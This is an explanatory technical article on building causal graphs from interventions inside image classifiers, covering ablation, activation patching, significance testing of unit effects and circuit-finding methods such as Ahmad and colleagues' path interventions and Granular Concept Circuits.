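# Causal graphs from interventions for auditing and repairing image classifiers

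## What it means to intervene inside an image classifier

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "zebra" or "freight car". Most are neural networks, which compute these scores through many steps of arithmetic, using constants called weights that are set by training on labelled pictures. Accuracy on test images measures how often the network is right, but not whether its "freight car" score depends on the shape of the car or on the graffiti that covers many of the freight cars in the training set. Graffiti would be a spurious cue here, a feature that is correlated with a class in the training images but does not define it.

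To find out which internal parts of an image classifier affect its scores, an investigator can switch one off, run the same images again and record how the scores change. The parts that matter and the links between them form an explanatory graph for one class or one behaviour. People build these graphs to audit a classifier, and sometimes to repair it, which means removing a fault while keeping the rest of its behaviour.

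### From pixels to class scores

A convolutional neural network (CNN) processes an image in layers, each with a set of filters, which are small grids of weights. The network slides each filter across the layer's input, multiplies the weights by the values beneath them at every position, adds up the products and usually replaces negative sums with zero. The resulting grid, called the filter's channel, has high values wherever the input matches the filter's pattern. The first layer works on pixels and each later layer works on the channels before it, so later filters respond to combinations of earlier patterns. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, traced such combinations through InceptionV1, a CNN trained on the ImageNet photo collection. One of its channels responds to cars because its filter has positive weights for window channels at the top and wheel channels at the bottom.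 The last layer combines its inputs into one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and represents each patch as a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a series of blocks. In each block several attention heads move information between patches, and a small network known as a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each patch's vector separately. Heads and MLPs do not overwrite the vectors. They add to a running total, the residual stream, and Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, write one step of it as

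r(next layer) = r(this layer) + sum of head outputs + sum of MLP outputs.

A final layer computes the logits from the finished total. CLIP-family models, which match pictures to text, instead score each class by taking the dot product of the image's vector and the class name's vector.

A unit is any part of a network that an investigator can change separately, such as a neuron, a filter with its channel, or an attention head. An edge is a connection that carries one unit's output to a later unit. In a plain CNN, edges run from one layer to the next, and each has its own weights, such as the 5×5 grid between two curve-detecting channels in InceptionV1. A transformer has far more edges because every unit adds to the same stream, so each head's output reaches all later blocks. The number of edges grows with the square of the number of layers and with the square of the number of heads per layer.

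### The network as a causal model

A structural causal model consists of variables, functions that set each variable's value from the values of its direct causes, and outside influences that the model does not explain. Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, pointed out that a feedforward network has this form. Its neurons are the variables, each layer's arithmetic supplies the functions, and whatever produced the picture is the outside influence.

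The notation do(Z = z) comes from Judea Pearl's theory of causality. It means replacing the function that normally sets Z with the constant z and leaving every other function unchanged. This differs from selecting cases where Z equals z. Images on which a wheel channel happens to be zero are mostly images without cars, so their low car scores are weak evidence about the channel's effect. Setting the channel to zero on a picture of a car, by contrast, changes the channel without removing the car. Ahmad, Bereux and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*, apply the same operator to connections, multiplying the weights on an edge by a factor that can go down to zero.

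The average treatment effect is the mean change in an output that an intervention causes over a set of images. Ahmad and colleagues write it in their supplement as

ATE = E[y | do(z1)] − E[y | do(z0)],

where E is the mean over images of one class, z1 removes an edge and z0 leaves the network as it was.

In a toy network, a wheel unit w and a window unit v feed the car score, with car = 2w + v. The wheel unit also feeds the truck score, with truck = w + c, where c responds to cargo beds. On four images, w has the values 3, 2, 1 and 0. The intervention do(w = 0) lowers the car score by 6, 4, 2 and 0, so its average treatment effect on that score is −3. It also lowers the truck score by 1.5 on average. Cutting only the edge from w to the car score has the same effect on the car score but doesn't change the truck score, which is why some investigators prefer to intervene on edges rather than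 whole units.

An investigator can run the same image through a classifier twice, with and without a change, and keep everything else the same. The investigator can therefore observe the effect on a single image (−6 for the first image above) instead of estimating it. Researchers in medicine and economics cannot do this. A patient either takes a drug or does not, and nobody observes both outcomes, so a trial has to compare groups of different people. Where a trial is impossible, the analyst has to argue that no hidden common cause explains the difference. The investigator of a classifier also knows how the network's parts are connected before the experiment starts, and can change any part and repeat any run. These advantages apply only inside the network. Why grass and cows appear together in photographs is a question about the world, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues allow for a hidden common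 cause behind neighbouring pixels.

### Which unit, which value, which images, which output

Even with full control over the network, an experimenter must first choose which units to intervene on. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) surveys the options and describes a trade-off in which finer units are more numerous. Whole layers are few, but learning that a layer matters explains very little. Single neurons are fine-grained and easy to list, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues observe that if two neurons with five meanings each share an edge, that edge stands for 25 possible connections, which nobody can examine separately. Weighted combinations of neurons sometimes match human concepts better, but there are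 infinitely many of them, and finding the useful ones takes extra training on top of the network.

The number of units in a model depends heavily on what we count as a unit. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) divides a ResNet-50, a common CNN, into 22,720 filters, and a standard vision transformer into 82,944 rows of its weight matrices. The same transformer has 156 units if we count only attention heads and MLPs.

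An intervention also requires choosing a value to set. Ablation is any intervention that removes a unit's or edge's normal contribution. Zero ablation sets the signal to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over some collection of images. In the toy network the average of w is 1.5, and setting w to 1.5 changes the car score by −3, −1, +1 and +3. The average treatment effect is therefore zero, even though the wheel unit's role in the network has not changed. Anyone who uses mean ablation has to look at the size of the changes or the loss in accuracy, not the signed average of the changes.

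Zero ablation has another weakness, which is that the later layers may never have received a zero from that unit during training. Shah and colleagues warn that ablation "is not removal", since it pushes the signals that follow into an unfamiliar range. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of information about the input. Spoofing is the insertion of misleading information, so that the later layers process the input as if it were a different one, or in a way they processed no training input. Li and Janson searched for the constant that does the least damage, a method they call optimal ablation. No constant contains information about the particular input, so any extra damage from using zero or the mean must be spoofing. They compared the three on GPT-2-small, a language model, using sentences that call for the right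 name at the end. For the median head or MLP, the best constant did 11.1% of the damage that zero did and 33.0% of the damage that the mean did. On that task, most of what zero ablation measured was therefore not lost information. The difference may well be smaller in a CNN, which turns negative sums into zeros, so its later layers often receive zeros in training. This reason does not apply to a vision transformer.

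Activation patching replaces values inside the network with real ones from another run instead of invented ones. The investigator runs the network on two inputs, a clean one and a corrupted one that lacks the feature of interest, and copies the signal of a unit or edge from one run into the other. Swapping one word is enough to corrupt a text input, but a corrupted image is harder to make. Żukowska and colleagues use photographs from which software has cut out the animal or object and filled the hole with plausible background. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend patching over ablation in most situations, partly because it keeps the network closer to its normal range. However, patching finds only the parts that respond to the difference between the two inputs. Pairing a zebra with an empty savanna should reveal the parts that respond to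 the animal. Pairing it with a horse in the same pose should instead reveal parts that respond to something closer to stripes, and leave out those that respond to four-legged bodies in general.

The measured effect depends just as much on the set of images. The effect of do(w = 0) is −5 over the first two toy images and −1 over the last two. InceptionV1 has mirrored pathways for left-facing and right-facing dog heads, which meet in units that respond to both. Cutting the left-facing pathway should impair recognition of left-facing dogs but not right-facing ones, so an average over a mixed set would describe neither group. An audit can also miss a rare cue this way, since a unit that responds to graffiti can look unimportant merely because few of the sampled freight cars have any.

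Finally, the measured effect depends on which output we choose. In the toy network, do(w = 0) lowers the car score by 3 on average, but it lowers the car's lead over the truck by only 1.5, because the wheel unit supports both. Probabilities are a worse measure. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability. Accuracy changes only when the top answer changes. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the difference between two logits most, but they caution that it can also improve when a crude intervention lowers the wrong answer's logit more than the right one's, and they advise computing several measures.

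### Necessary and sufficient parts

A part is necessary for a behaviour if removing it destroys the behaviour. It is sufficient if the part alone preserves the behaviour when everything else is out of action. Heimersheim and Nanda show how far the two can come apart with a unit C that depends on A and B:

- C = A AND B: removing either A or B stops C, and neither is enough alone.
- C = A OR B: removing either A or B changes nothing, and each is enough alone.

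Removing parts one at a time identifies both A and B when the output needs both (the AND case), but misses both when either is enough (the OR case). Restoring parts one at a time to an otherwise corrupted run gives the opposite result.

OR-like redundancy occurs in trained networks. In language models, removing one attention head can cause a backup head to take over part of its role. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost contribution, so removing the original head still had an effect, but a much smaller one than its normal contribution. Tests of sufficiency can also miss parts of the computation. Restoring a single late unit, such as the channel that responds to whole cars, may restore the correct answer because that channel has already combined the results of earlier layers. The test therefore reveals little about how information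 about the wheels and windows reached that channel.

### Attribution maps

The more familiar way to explain a prediction is an attribution map, which scores each pixel or region of the image by how much it contributed to the prediction. Some methods compute a gradient, the rate at which the class score changes as a pixel changes. Others cover part of the image and run the network again.

Ahmad and colleagues' description of such methods as correlation-based seems too harsh for some of them. Covering a patch is an intervention, though only on the input, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues show that the gradient itself is the limit of a causal effect on one image as the change becomes very small. But the map leaves out everything between the pixels and the score. A bright patch on a wolf's head shows that the head affected the score, but not which channels responded to it, how their signals combined,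 or whether the same channels also raise the score for sled dogs. It therefore doesn't identify which part to repair. And when a map looks wrong, you can't tell from it whether the fault is in the method or the network.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues raise a further objection to Integrated Gradients, a standard attribution method, using the function y = ab and the starting point a = 2, b = 2. The method gives a = 3 an attribution of about 3.5 when b is 5, and about 51 when b is 100. They regard this as misleading, since a has the same value both times, and they prefer to average over the other inputs. But when b is 100, raising a from 2 to 3 does add 100 to the output. Integrated Gradients describes an input's effect in one image, while averaging describes its effect across images in general, and the work on graphs is divided in the same way.

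### Where the graphs came from

The term "explanatory graph" comes from *Interpreting CNN Knowledge Via An Explanatory Graph* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2017), which built its graph without interventions. The method fits a statistical model to the channels of trained CNNs, working down from the top layer, without any labels for object parts. Each node is a part pattern, such as a horse's ear, which the method separates from the other patterns that the same filter responds to. An edge joins two patterns in neighbouring layers that tend to be active together and keep the same relative position. An edge between an ear pattern and a face pattern is evidence that ears and faces occur together on horses, but not that either pattern affects the score for "horse". A follow-up, *Explanatory Graphs for CNNs* (2018), describes the graph as "just a rough representation of CNN knowledge".

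Two years later, Chattopadhyay and colleagues introduced the causal vocabulary, but they eliminated the hidden neurons by substituting each one's formula into the next until only inputs and outputs remained. They then measured the average effect of each input. *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (2023) extends this by splitting an input's total effect into a direct part and a part that runs through other inputs, but it also considers only the first and last layers.

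Olah and colleagues instead studied the network's interior by hand, weight by weight. They called a set of features and the weights joining them a circuit. Later work reserves the word for a subgraph that lets the network perform a behaviour even when no other part works normally. Olah and colleagues also proposed testing whether someone understands a circuit by having them predict the effect of editing its weights. *Curve Circuits* (2021) reports a stringent version of this test, in which researchers set weights by hand to create artificial curve detectors that respond approximately as the originals do. The manual work took thousands of hours for part of one network. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) trace this style of research to vision models and note that many of its practitioners then moved on to transformers. The automatic methods for finding circuits made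 of edges were developed mainly for language models, and researchers have only recently applied them to image models.

### Three views

Current work on image classifiers takes three approaches. Ahmad and colleagues test the outgoing connections of one unit at a time, working back from the class score, because testing every possible connection would take too much computation. In each layer, they weaken or cut all the weights from a unit to the units already kept in the next layer, and they keep the unit if the class score falls by more than chance would explain. Żukowska and colleagues look for the smallest working subgraph by discarding edges as long as the classifier still works without them. Shah and colleagues ablate many random sets of parts and fit a formula that predicts the score of a given image after any such ablation, without drawing a graph.

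Intervention methods differ in whether they include a part because it has a significant effect of its own, belongs to a group that is sufficient, or contributes to accurate predictions. They also differ in whether they disturb parts singly or together, which affects whether they detect redundant parts, and in whether they explain a class or a single image. The deepest difference concerns the edges. Shah and colleagues fit a sum with one number for each part and no terms for connections between parts. If such a sum predicts the effects of interventions well, a graph's edges need some other justification, such as showing where a cut would remove a fault and leave everything else intact.

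## Testing every connection for its effect on a class

A channel can be active in every picture of a handwritten 3 and still have no influence on the score for "3", because the later layers give its signal no weight. Zhang and colleagues' graph could well include such a channel, since it joins patterns that tend to be active together. Cutting the channel's outgoing connections would reveal that it has no influence, because the score would not change. Neither the graph nor an attribution map would reveal this.

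Ahmad and colleagues posted their method as a preprint in May 2023 and published it in 2024 at WACV, a computer vision conference. They object that attribution maps pick up noise and spurious correlations, and that nobody can use them to check a claim about the inside of a network. The best argument for their method is that it gives an engineer places in the network to inspect, as well as a region of the image. In their example, ResNet18, a fairly small ImageNet classifier, labels a photograph of a white wolf as a malamute, a kind of sled dog. The graph leads to two units, one that responds to the top of the animal's head and another that responds to its body. The method needs no extra training and no labels for object parts.

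Drawing one graph per class also shows effects that an average over all classes would hide. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports that removing one unit does little to a CNN's overall accuracy but badly damages its accuracy on some classes. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) removed units from a tiny network that classifies handwritten digits from MNIST. Removing one unit lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 percentage points but raised accuracy on 5s by 5.7.

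### From the class score down to the pixels

The algorithm starts at the output and works backwards:

1. Choose a class, such as "3", and collect images of it. The definition of the effect assumes that the classifier labels these images correctly.
2. Take a unit in the last hidden layer and multiply the weight on its edge to the class score by a factor β. By default β is 0, which cuts the edge.
3. Run the images with and without the change. The effect on each image is the score with the changed weight minus the score with the original weight, where the score is the logit, before softmax.
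4. Test whether the effect differs from zero by more than chance would explain, at the 5% level.
5. Keep the unit if the cut significantly lowers the score. Set it aside if the cut significantly raises the score. Otherwise ignore it.
6. Move down one layer. For each unit there, change all its edges to the kept units at once and measure the effect on the class score again. Repeat until you reach the input.

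Ahmad and colleagues call the units they keep "necessary" or "critical" and the ones they set aside "noisy" or "harmful". They later try to repair the classifier by switching off the harmful units. "Necessary" is a strong word here, because a unit qualifies if removing it detectably lowers the score, even if the classifier can still recognise the class.

In their repeat runs, they weakened edges instead of cutting them, drawing β at random from a narrow band around a value between 0.01 and 0.5. In the last hidden layer, this can't change the test result. The class score is a weighted sum of that layer's signals, so halving a weight instead of cutting the edge halves the effect on every image, and the ratio of the average effect to its spread stays the same. In earlier layers, where signals pass through more layers before reaching the class score, the choice of β could matter.

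Using only the kept units as targets saves a lot of computation, but the method then doesn't test every connection. It tests edges one at a time only where they lead directly to the class score. Suppose a lower unit feeds two kept units, raising the class score by 3 through one and lowering it by 1 through the other. Cutting both edges together lowers the score by 2, so the method keeps the unit, but the graph doesn't show that one of the edges lowers the score. If the contributions were +3 and −3, the method would drop the unit even though both kept units depend on it.

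*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) treats this as a general problem with causal graphs. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The survival depends on the ducking and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the survival does not depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have lived without it. Similarly, a unit in a network can strongly affect a second unit that strongly affects the output, yet have little effect on the output itself. Keeping only the units that affect the output therefore misses some of the parts that explain how the kept units get their signals, while keeping every local influence produces a graph too large to read. In a published circuit from Pythia 70M, a small language model, a feature for continuing number sequences had no incoming edges. When Mueller measured effects on that feature's activation instead of on the model's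 output, its sources appeared, including detectors for particular numbers and for lists of numbers. An investigator could do the same with any kept unit in an image classifier.

The measured effect may understate a channel's contribution in a ResNet. ResNets have shortcut connections that carry a signal around a block of layers and add it back in afterwards. The algorithm, as Ahmad and colleagues describe it, changes only the weights between one layer and the next, so a channel that loses those edges may still affect the class score through a shortcut.

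### The graphs for 3 and 8

Ahmad and colleagues print two complete graphs in their supplement, both for LeNet. LeNet is an early CNN with two convolutional layers (conv1 and conv2) followed by two fully connected hidden layers (fc1 and fc2), where each unit receives a signal from every unit in the previous layer. The middle two layer sizes below are those of the standard LeNet.

| Layer | Units in the layer | Kept for 3 | Kept for 8 | Kept for both (unit numbers) |
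|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0, 2, 4 |
| conv2 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 4, 6, 7, 10 |
| fc1 | 120 | 8 | 12 | 34, 69, 83 |
| fc2 | 84 | 13 | 14 | 31, 47, 70, 71, 80 |

Each graph keeps about one hidden unit in seven. The graphs for 3 and 8 have the same first layer, and all four conv2 channels kept for 8 also appear in the graph for 3. They differ more in later layers, which fits the usual view that early layers detect strokes and later layers combine them into digits. Still, they share three units in fc1 and five in fc2, while two random selections of the same sizes would share about one and two. This extra overlap may arise because the right side of an 8 looks like a 3, or because some units send strong signals whatever the digit. Two graphs aren't enough to tell, but a graph for 1, which has no curves, would help.

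If we join each kept unit to every kept unit in the next layer, the graph for 3 has 205 edges, including those between hidden units and those from hidden units to the score. The algorithm individually tested only the 13 edges from fc2 to the score.

Building the graph for one class from 100 images took 23 seconds for LeNet on MNIST, using a desktop machine with one Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics card. Among the ImageNet classifiers, a small ConvNeXt took 19 minutes, ResNet18 took 35 minutes, MobileNetV2 took 44 minutes and ResNet50V2 took 2 hours 54 minutes. These times are manageable for an auditor who cares about a few classes, but building graphs for all 1,000 ImageNet classes with ResNet50V2 would take about four months on the same machine.

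Those times for the larger networks (all but ResNet18) already include a shortcut. In each layer, Ahmad and colleagues skip the 10% of weights whose overall size, or norm, is closest to the layer's average, reasoning that these weights are probably similar to each other. Similar size seems a doubtful sign of similar function for filters, because a filter for horizontal edges and one for vertical edges can have the same norm. Since some weights are skipped, a connection missing from one of these graphs may never have been tested.

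### Turning a graph into a picture

A list of unit numbers isn't much of an explanation for a particular photograph, so Ahmad and colleagues also derive a map from the graph. For a kept unit i with J kept parents in the layer below, they compute

s(i) = (1/J) × [f(w(1,i), a(1)) + … + f(w(J,i), a(J))],

where a(j) is the signal of parent j, w(j,i) is the weight or filter on the edge from j to i, and f is the layer's normal operation. In a convolutional layer, the result is a small grid with high values where the kept parents push unit i up. They enlarge the grid to the size of the image and rescale it. For their comparison with attribution maps, they combine the grids of all the critical units in the last convolutional layer.

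The formula resembles what the network computes, except that it averages instead of summing, which affects only the scale, and it leaves out every parent that is not in the graph. Suppose that at some position two parents in the graph contribute 4 and 2, and the omitted parents together contribute −7. The network's sum is −1, so a unit that replaces negative sums with zero outputs zero there, but the map has the value 3. A bright spot shows where the parents in the graph raise the unit's input, but the unit may not respond there. Leaving out the other parents may be one reason the maps look clean.

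Overlap between graphs also makes their maps more alike. The graphs for 3 and 8 keep the same three conv1 channels, so for any image the formula gives identical grids for conv2 channel 4 in both. Any difference between the two explanations must come from which units the graphs include or from later layers.

### Redundant units

A small network shows what the method finds and what it misses. Its last hidden layer has three units, h, a3 and a4, and the class score is

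score = 3h + 2a4 − a3.

One layer down, a1 and a2 feed h, which adds their signals but can't exceed 2, so h = min(2, a1 + a2). On this image, a1 = a2 = 2 and a3 = a4 = 1, so h = 2 and the score is 6 + 2 − 1 = 7.

| Cut | Score after the cut | Effect | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| h | 1 | −6 | kept |
| a4 | 5 | −2 | kept |
| a3 | 8 | +1 | set aside as harmful |
| a1 | 7 | 0 | ignored |
| a2 | 7 | 0 | ignored |
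| a1 and a2 together | 1 | −6 | never tested |

If the other images give the same results, the method correctly finds and ranks the two units in the top layer that support the class, and identifies the one that opposes it. It finds nothing in the layer below, because a1 and a2 each supply enough to fill h alone. The finished graph therefore contains h, the most important unit in the network, but doesn't show where its signal comes from. It also leaves out anything that works only through a1 and a2, because they never become targets.

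Weakening edges instead of cutting them makes no difference, because a2 still supplies 2 whatever fraction of a1 remains. Measuring the effect on h instead of the class score, as Mueller did with Pythia, wouldn't help, because h doesn't change either. Repeating the test would give the same wrong result each time.

Philosophers call this kind of OR redundancy overdetermination, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes it as the main difficulty for methods that explain networks by intervening on them.

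In their preprint, Ahmad and colleagues acknowledged that methods for ranking neurons are sensitive to correlations between neurons. They wrote that path interventions mitigate this problem, but the published version omits that claim. The worked example suggests that path interventions don't mitigate it, at least when the correlated neurons can substitute for each other.

It is less clear how often real image classifiers contain such pairs. Meyes and colleagues removed pairs of units from their digit network. With either one of two particular units removed, the network still classified more than half of the 6s correctly, but with both removed it misclassified them. Because Meyes and colleagues measured accuracy rather than logits, this result could come from redundancy or from effects that simply add up. For example, if the logit for 6 leads its nearest rival by 3 points and removing either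 unit reduces that lead by 2, removing one unit leaves the answer unchanged, while removing both changes it. In that case, a method that works on logits would detect both units.

Mueller expects that contributions usually add up in this way, and notes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Later evidence from language models partly supports him. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, took groups of 12 neurons and intervened on all 4,096 subsets of each. On questions that need two steps of reasoning, the sum of the single-neuron effects, after rescaling, accounted for 84% to 90% of the variation between subsets. But Yavuz chose the neurons for their measured or estimated effects when changed one at a time, which would have excluded a pair like a1 and a2.

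More varied images can expose some redundant units. If a2 is silent on one image in ten, cutting a1 causes a 6-point drop on that image and no drop on the other nine, so its average effect is −0.6. With 100 images, that effect is statistically significant, and a1 enters the graph. If no image separates the two units, only a joint intervention can expose them. Neuron Shapley, for instance, averages a unit's effect over many sets of other units that are switched on or off, and would assign 3 points each to a1 and a2. Ahmad and colleagues reject it because it takes too much computation. Testing every pair would also take too much computation. A ResNet-50 has 22,720 filters by Shah and colleagues' count, which makes about 258 million pairs. At the speed of the ResNet50V2 run, roughly half a second per filter, testing them all for one class would take almost four years.

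### What counts as a significant effect

Ahmad and colleagues write their criterion as P{effect = 0} < 0.05. A significance test gives the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the true effect were zero, not the probability that a unit has no effect, as the notation suggests. Calculating this chance requires a null distribution, the spread of results to expect when there is no effect.

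Ahmad and colleagues used a z-test in the preprint, reasoning that the training set has enough images to make the null distribution approximately normal. The published version uses a two-sided t-test, which allows for small samples, and takes its images from the validation set. The change makes sense for ImageNet, because its validation set has only 50 images per class and the researchers held some of those back for testing.

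The paper is less clear about what a unit's effect is compared with. Its null hypothesis is that intervening on one unit's paths leaves the predictions unchanged. The natural test of this is whether the unit's average effect across all the images differs from zero. But the supplement refers to the mean and variance "over all possible changes in one subgraph", which suggests a comparison with the other units in the same layer.

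The two tests can give opposite answers. For example, removing a unit might lower the score by 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 across images, in a layer where the units' average effects have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. With 100 images, the unit's t-statistic is −2, just enough to pass a test against zero, but its effect is well within the normal range for the layer. Conversely, if removing any unit in a layer lowers the score by about 3, a test against zero keeps them all, while a test for standing out from the layer keeps few or none.

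LeNet's own graphs don't settle the matter. In a version of LeNet that replaces negative sums with zero, as most modern versions do, no unit in fc2 outputs a negative value, so cutting an edge with a positive weight can only lower the score or leave it unchanged. Such a unit would pass a test against zero if it were active, at equal strength, on just four of 100 images. That test should therefore keep most of the units with positive weights, unless many of them are inactive on 3s, but the graph for 3 keeps only 13 of 84 units. Comparing each unit with the rest of the layer might instead keep too few. If the effects were bell-shaped, about two units would fall far enough below the average, though a lopsided distribution could yield more.

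A third explanation may be that the test treated the scores with and without the cut as separate groups, since the supplement also describes it as testing a difference between "outcome distributions". Such a test would ignore the fact that every image appears in both groups. Suppose class scores vary between images with a standard deviation of 3, and a cut lowers every one of 100 scores by exactly 0.5. A two-group test would miss this effect (t is about −1.2), even though it is the same for every image. To reproduce the graphs, a reader would need the code, or at least a sentence stating which numbers went into the test.

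#### Many images

When the null hypothesis is an effect of zero, the test result depends as much on the number of images as on the size of the effect. The t-statistic grows with the square root of the sample size, so for the same classifier, the effect of 0.02 above has a t-statistic of −1 with 25 images, −2 with 100 and −20 with 10,000. Yoo and Ioannidis (2026), in *Addressing threats to validity in large dataset research*, describe the same problem in medicine, where a large enough database makes trivial effects look overwhelmingly certain. It also occurs in studies that relate brain damage to lost abilities, which closely resemble ablation experiments. *The impact of sample size on the reproducibility of voxel-based lesion-deficit mappings* reports a significant link between damage in one region and performance on a speech task in about 37% of repeated analyses with 30 patients, and in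 over 85% with 90 or more.

Few effects in a trained network are exactly zero, so with enough images, a test against zero will keep almost every unit that raises the class score at all. The graph's size then depends on how many images are used. Requiring a minimum effect size, such as 1% of the class score, would prevent this, but it would also discard some partly redundant units whose average effects are small because they matter on few images, such as a1 when a2 is occasionally inactive.

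#### Many tests

At the 5% level, one test in twenty gives a false positive when there is no effect. If none of LeNet's 226 hidden units had any effect, about 11 would still pass by chance, roughly half of them in the direction that the method keeps. For a ResNet-50's 22,720 filters, about 1,100 would pass. Ahmad and colleagues describe no correction for this. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides 5% by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of about two in a million for the ResNet-50. That would remove most chance results, but the effect of 0.02 would still pass with about 600 images. Yoo and Ioannidis likewise argue that corrections solve only part of the problem in medical databases, because trivial effects still pass.

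It seems better to compare the effect of removing each connection with the effect of removing connections that ought not to matter. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, do this for edges in circuits. They add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new edges and record how much the performance changes. Repeating this many times gives a null distribution for edges that are presumably useless. Removing an edge of the real circuit has to change performance more than removing most of those edges does. They also apply a Bonferroni correction. Of four circuits that earlier researchers had found in trained language models, two turned out to contain unnecessary edges.

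*Refit the Probe* (2026) compares each ablation with 500 random ones in the same layer of a sequence model. With 500 comparisons, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.002, which is low enough for its eight main tests. Testing 22,720 filters with a Bonferroni correction would require over 450,000 random ablations, so an investigator would have to narrow the candidates first.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a more drastic comparison, which is to run the whole method on a network with random weights. The title refers to a brain-scanning experiment in which an uncorrected analysis found signs of social perception in a dead fish. I expect a test against zero would do badly here. In a LeNet with random weights, about half the edges into the "3" score are positive, and cutting any of them lowers the score whenever the unit behind it is active. The method would therefore return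 a graph of "critical" units for a network that can't recognise digits. The graph would be accurate, because those units do raise the score, but it would not explain how anything recognises a 3. Ahmad and colleagues report no such control for the graphs, although running it on LeNet would take under a minute.

#### Large effects that are not about the class

Even a large, certain effect may have little to do with the class. Suppose that a4 in the worked example equals 1 on every image, whether the digit is a 3, an 8 or a 1. Cutting it still causes a 2-point drop, so the method keeps it, even though it only adds a constant. Yavuz found a similar case in a language model answering questions about capital cities. Setting 12 neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But giving the 12 neurons their values from other questions changed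 almost nothing, because those values were nearly the same every time. Cutting all of a unit's outgoing edges is equivalent to setting it to zero, so the path method can lead to the same mistake. A second run that replaces each kept unit's signal with its signal on images of other classes would catch it.

### Units without names

In their preprint, Ahmad and colleagues say that their work does not aim to extract "high-level abstractions that are interpretable to humans", which is the main limitation of their graphs. In the published version, they restrict this limitation to "non-expert users" and describe the method as a tool for experts who debug and improve models. The earlier wording seems more accurate to me. Unit 47 of fc2 is in the graphs for both 3 and 8, but even an expert can't tell from this what the unit responds to. The maps show where in an image a unit's kept parents are active,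 but someone still has to look at many images and decide what they have in common.

This is a serious gap for an audit. If a classifier relies on graffiti to recognise freight cars, the channel that responds to graffiti raises the "freight car" score on most of the sample. The method would therefore list that channel as critical, along with the channels for wheels and doors, rather than as harmful.

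## Keeping the smallest subgraph that still recognises the class

Cutting off any unit in one of Ahmad and colleagues' graphs lowers the class score, but these units may not be able to recognise the class without the rest of the network. In the worked example with h, a1 and a2, the graph contains h but neither of the units that feed it. If we ran only that graph, h would receive no signal and would add nothing to the score. Researchers who look for circuits instead seek the smallest part of the network that can do the task by itself.

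Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov argue in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) that meeting this requirement is what justifies studying a circuit in place of the whole network. If the two behave differently, even a correct account of the circuit can mislead readers about the network.

The subgraph also needs edges, because a list of units leaves out which units pass signals to which, and a score for a whole unit can hide what the unit does. In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) studied a small digit classifier with a unit that responds strongly to 3s but contributes little to the score for "3". They divided the unit's influence on that score into 16,384 paths through the two layers above it. The paths carried large positive and negative contributions that nearly cancelled, so testing the whole unit would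 suggest that it hardly matters for 3s. Yet these contributions were about as large as those to the scores for 8 and 9, where the unit's net effect is strong.

Edges also help with polysemantic units, which a list of units can only include or exclude whole. A circuit for cars can include the edge from InceptionV1's cat-and-car neuron to a car channel and leave out that neuron's edges to cat channels.

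### Keeping the top channels in each layer

The simplest way to find a circuit ignores edges. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) use the usual procedure as a baseline for their own method. They run 50 images of a class through the network and score every channel by its average activation, its typical rank among the other channels, or its relevance, a gradient-based estimate of how much the channel affects the output. They keep the same top fraction of channels in every layer, set the rest to zero and measure how often the remaining network recognises images of the class.

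Relevance indicates a channel's influence better than average activation does, because an active channel may have no effect on the class score. With either measure, the edges add no information beyond the choice of channels, because the circuit includes every connection between two kept channels.

The circuits are also large. In ResNet-101, Anani and colleagues chose among 3,840 channels at the outputs of four groups of layers. When they selected channels by relevance, accuracy peaked at 83% with 70% of the channels kept, or about 2,700. The whole network scored 78% on the same images. They attribute the drop in accuracy at larger sizes to the return of channels that support competing classes. Removing some of the channels that support the horse class will make a network recognise more zebras, but it may also make it misclassify more horses as zebras, and a test that uses only zebra pictures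 can't detect this.

### Linking channels by concept

*Granular Concept Circuits*, by Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), builds the links explicitly. The method starts from a single image and works forwards:

1. Find the "root" channels, whose activation on this image is in the top 1% for the dataset.
2. Set a root channel to zero and record how far each channel in the next layer falls. Each fall, divided by the total of all the falls, is a Neuron Sensitivity Score. Rises count as zero.
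3. List the images that activate each channel most. The Semantic Flow Score is the share of the root's top images that are also top images for the next channel.
4. Link the two channels if the sensitivity is unusually high and the overlap is above the layer's average. Repeat from each newly linked channel.

Each root produces its own circuit, so one image has several. A picture of a scoreboard yielded 17 in ResNet50, including circuits for the sky, flags and a clock. The top images also give some idea of what each channel responds to, which a unit number does not.

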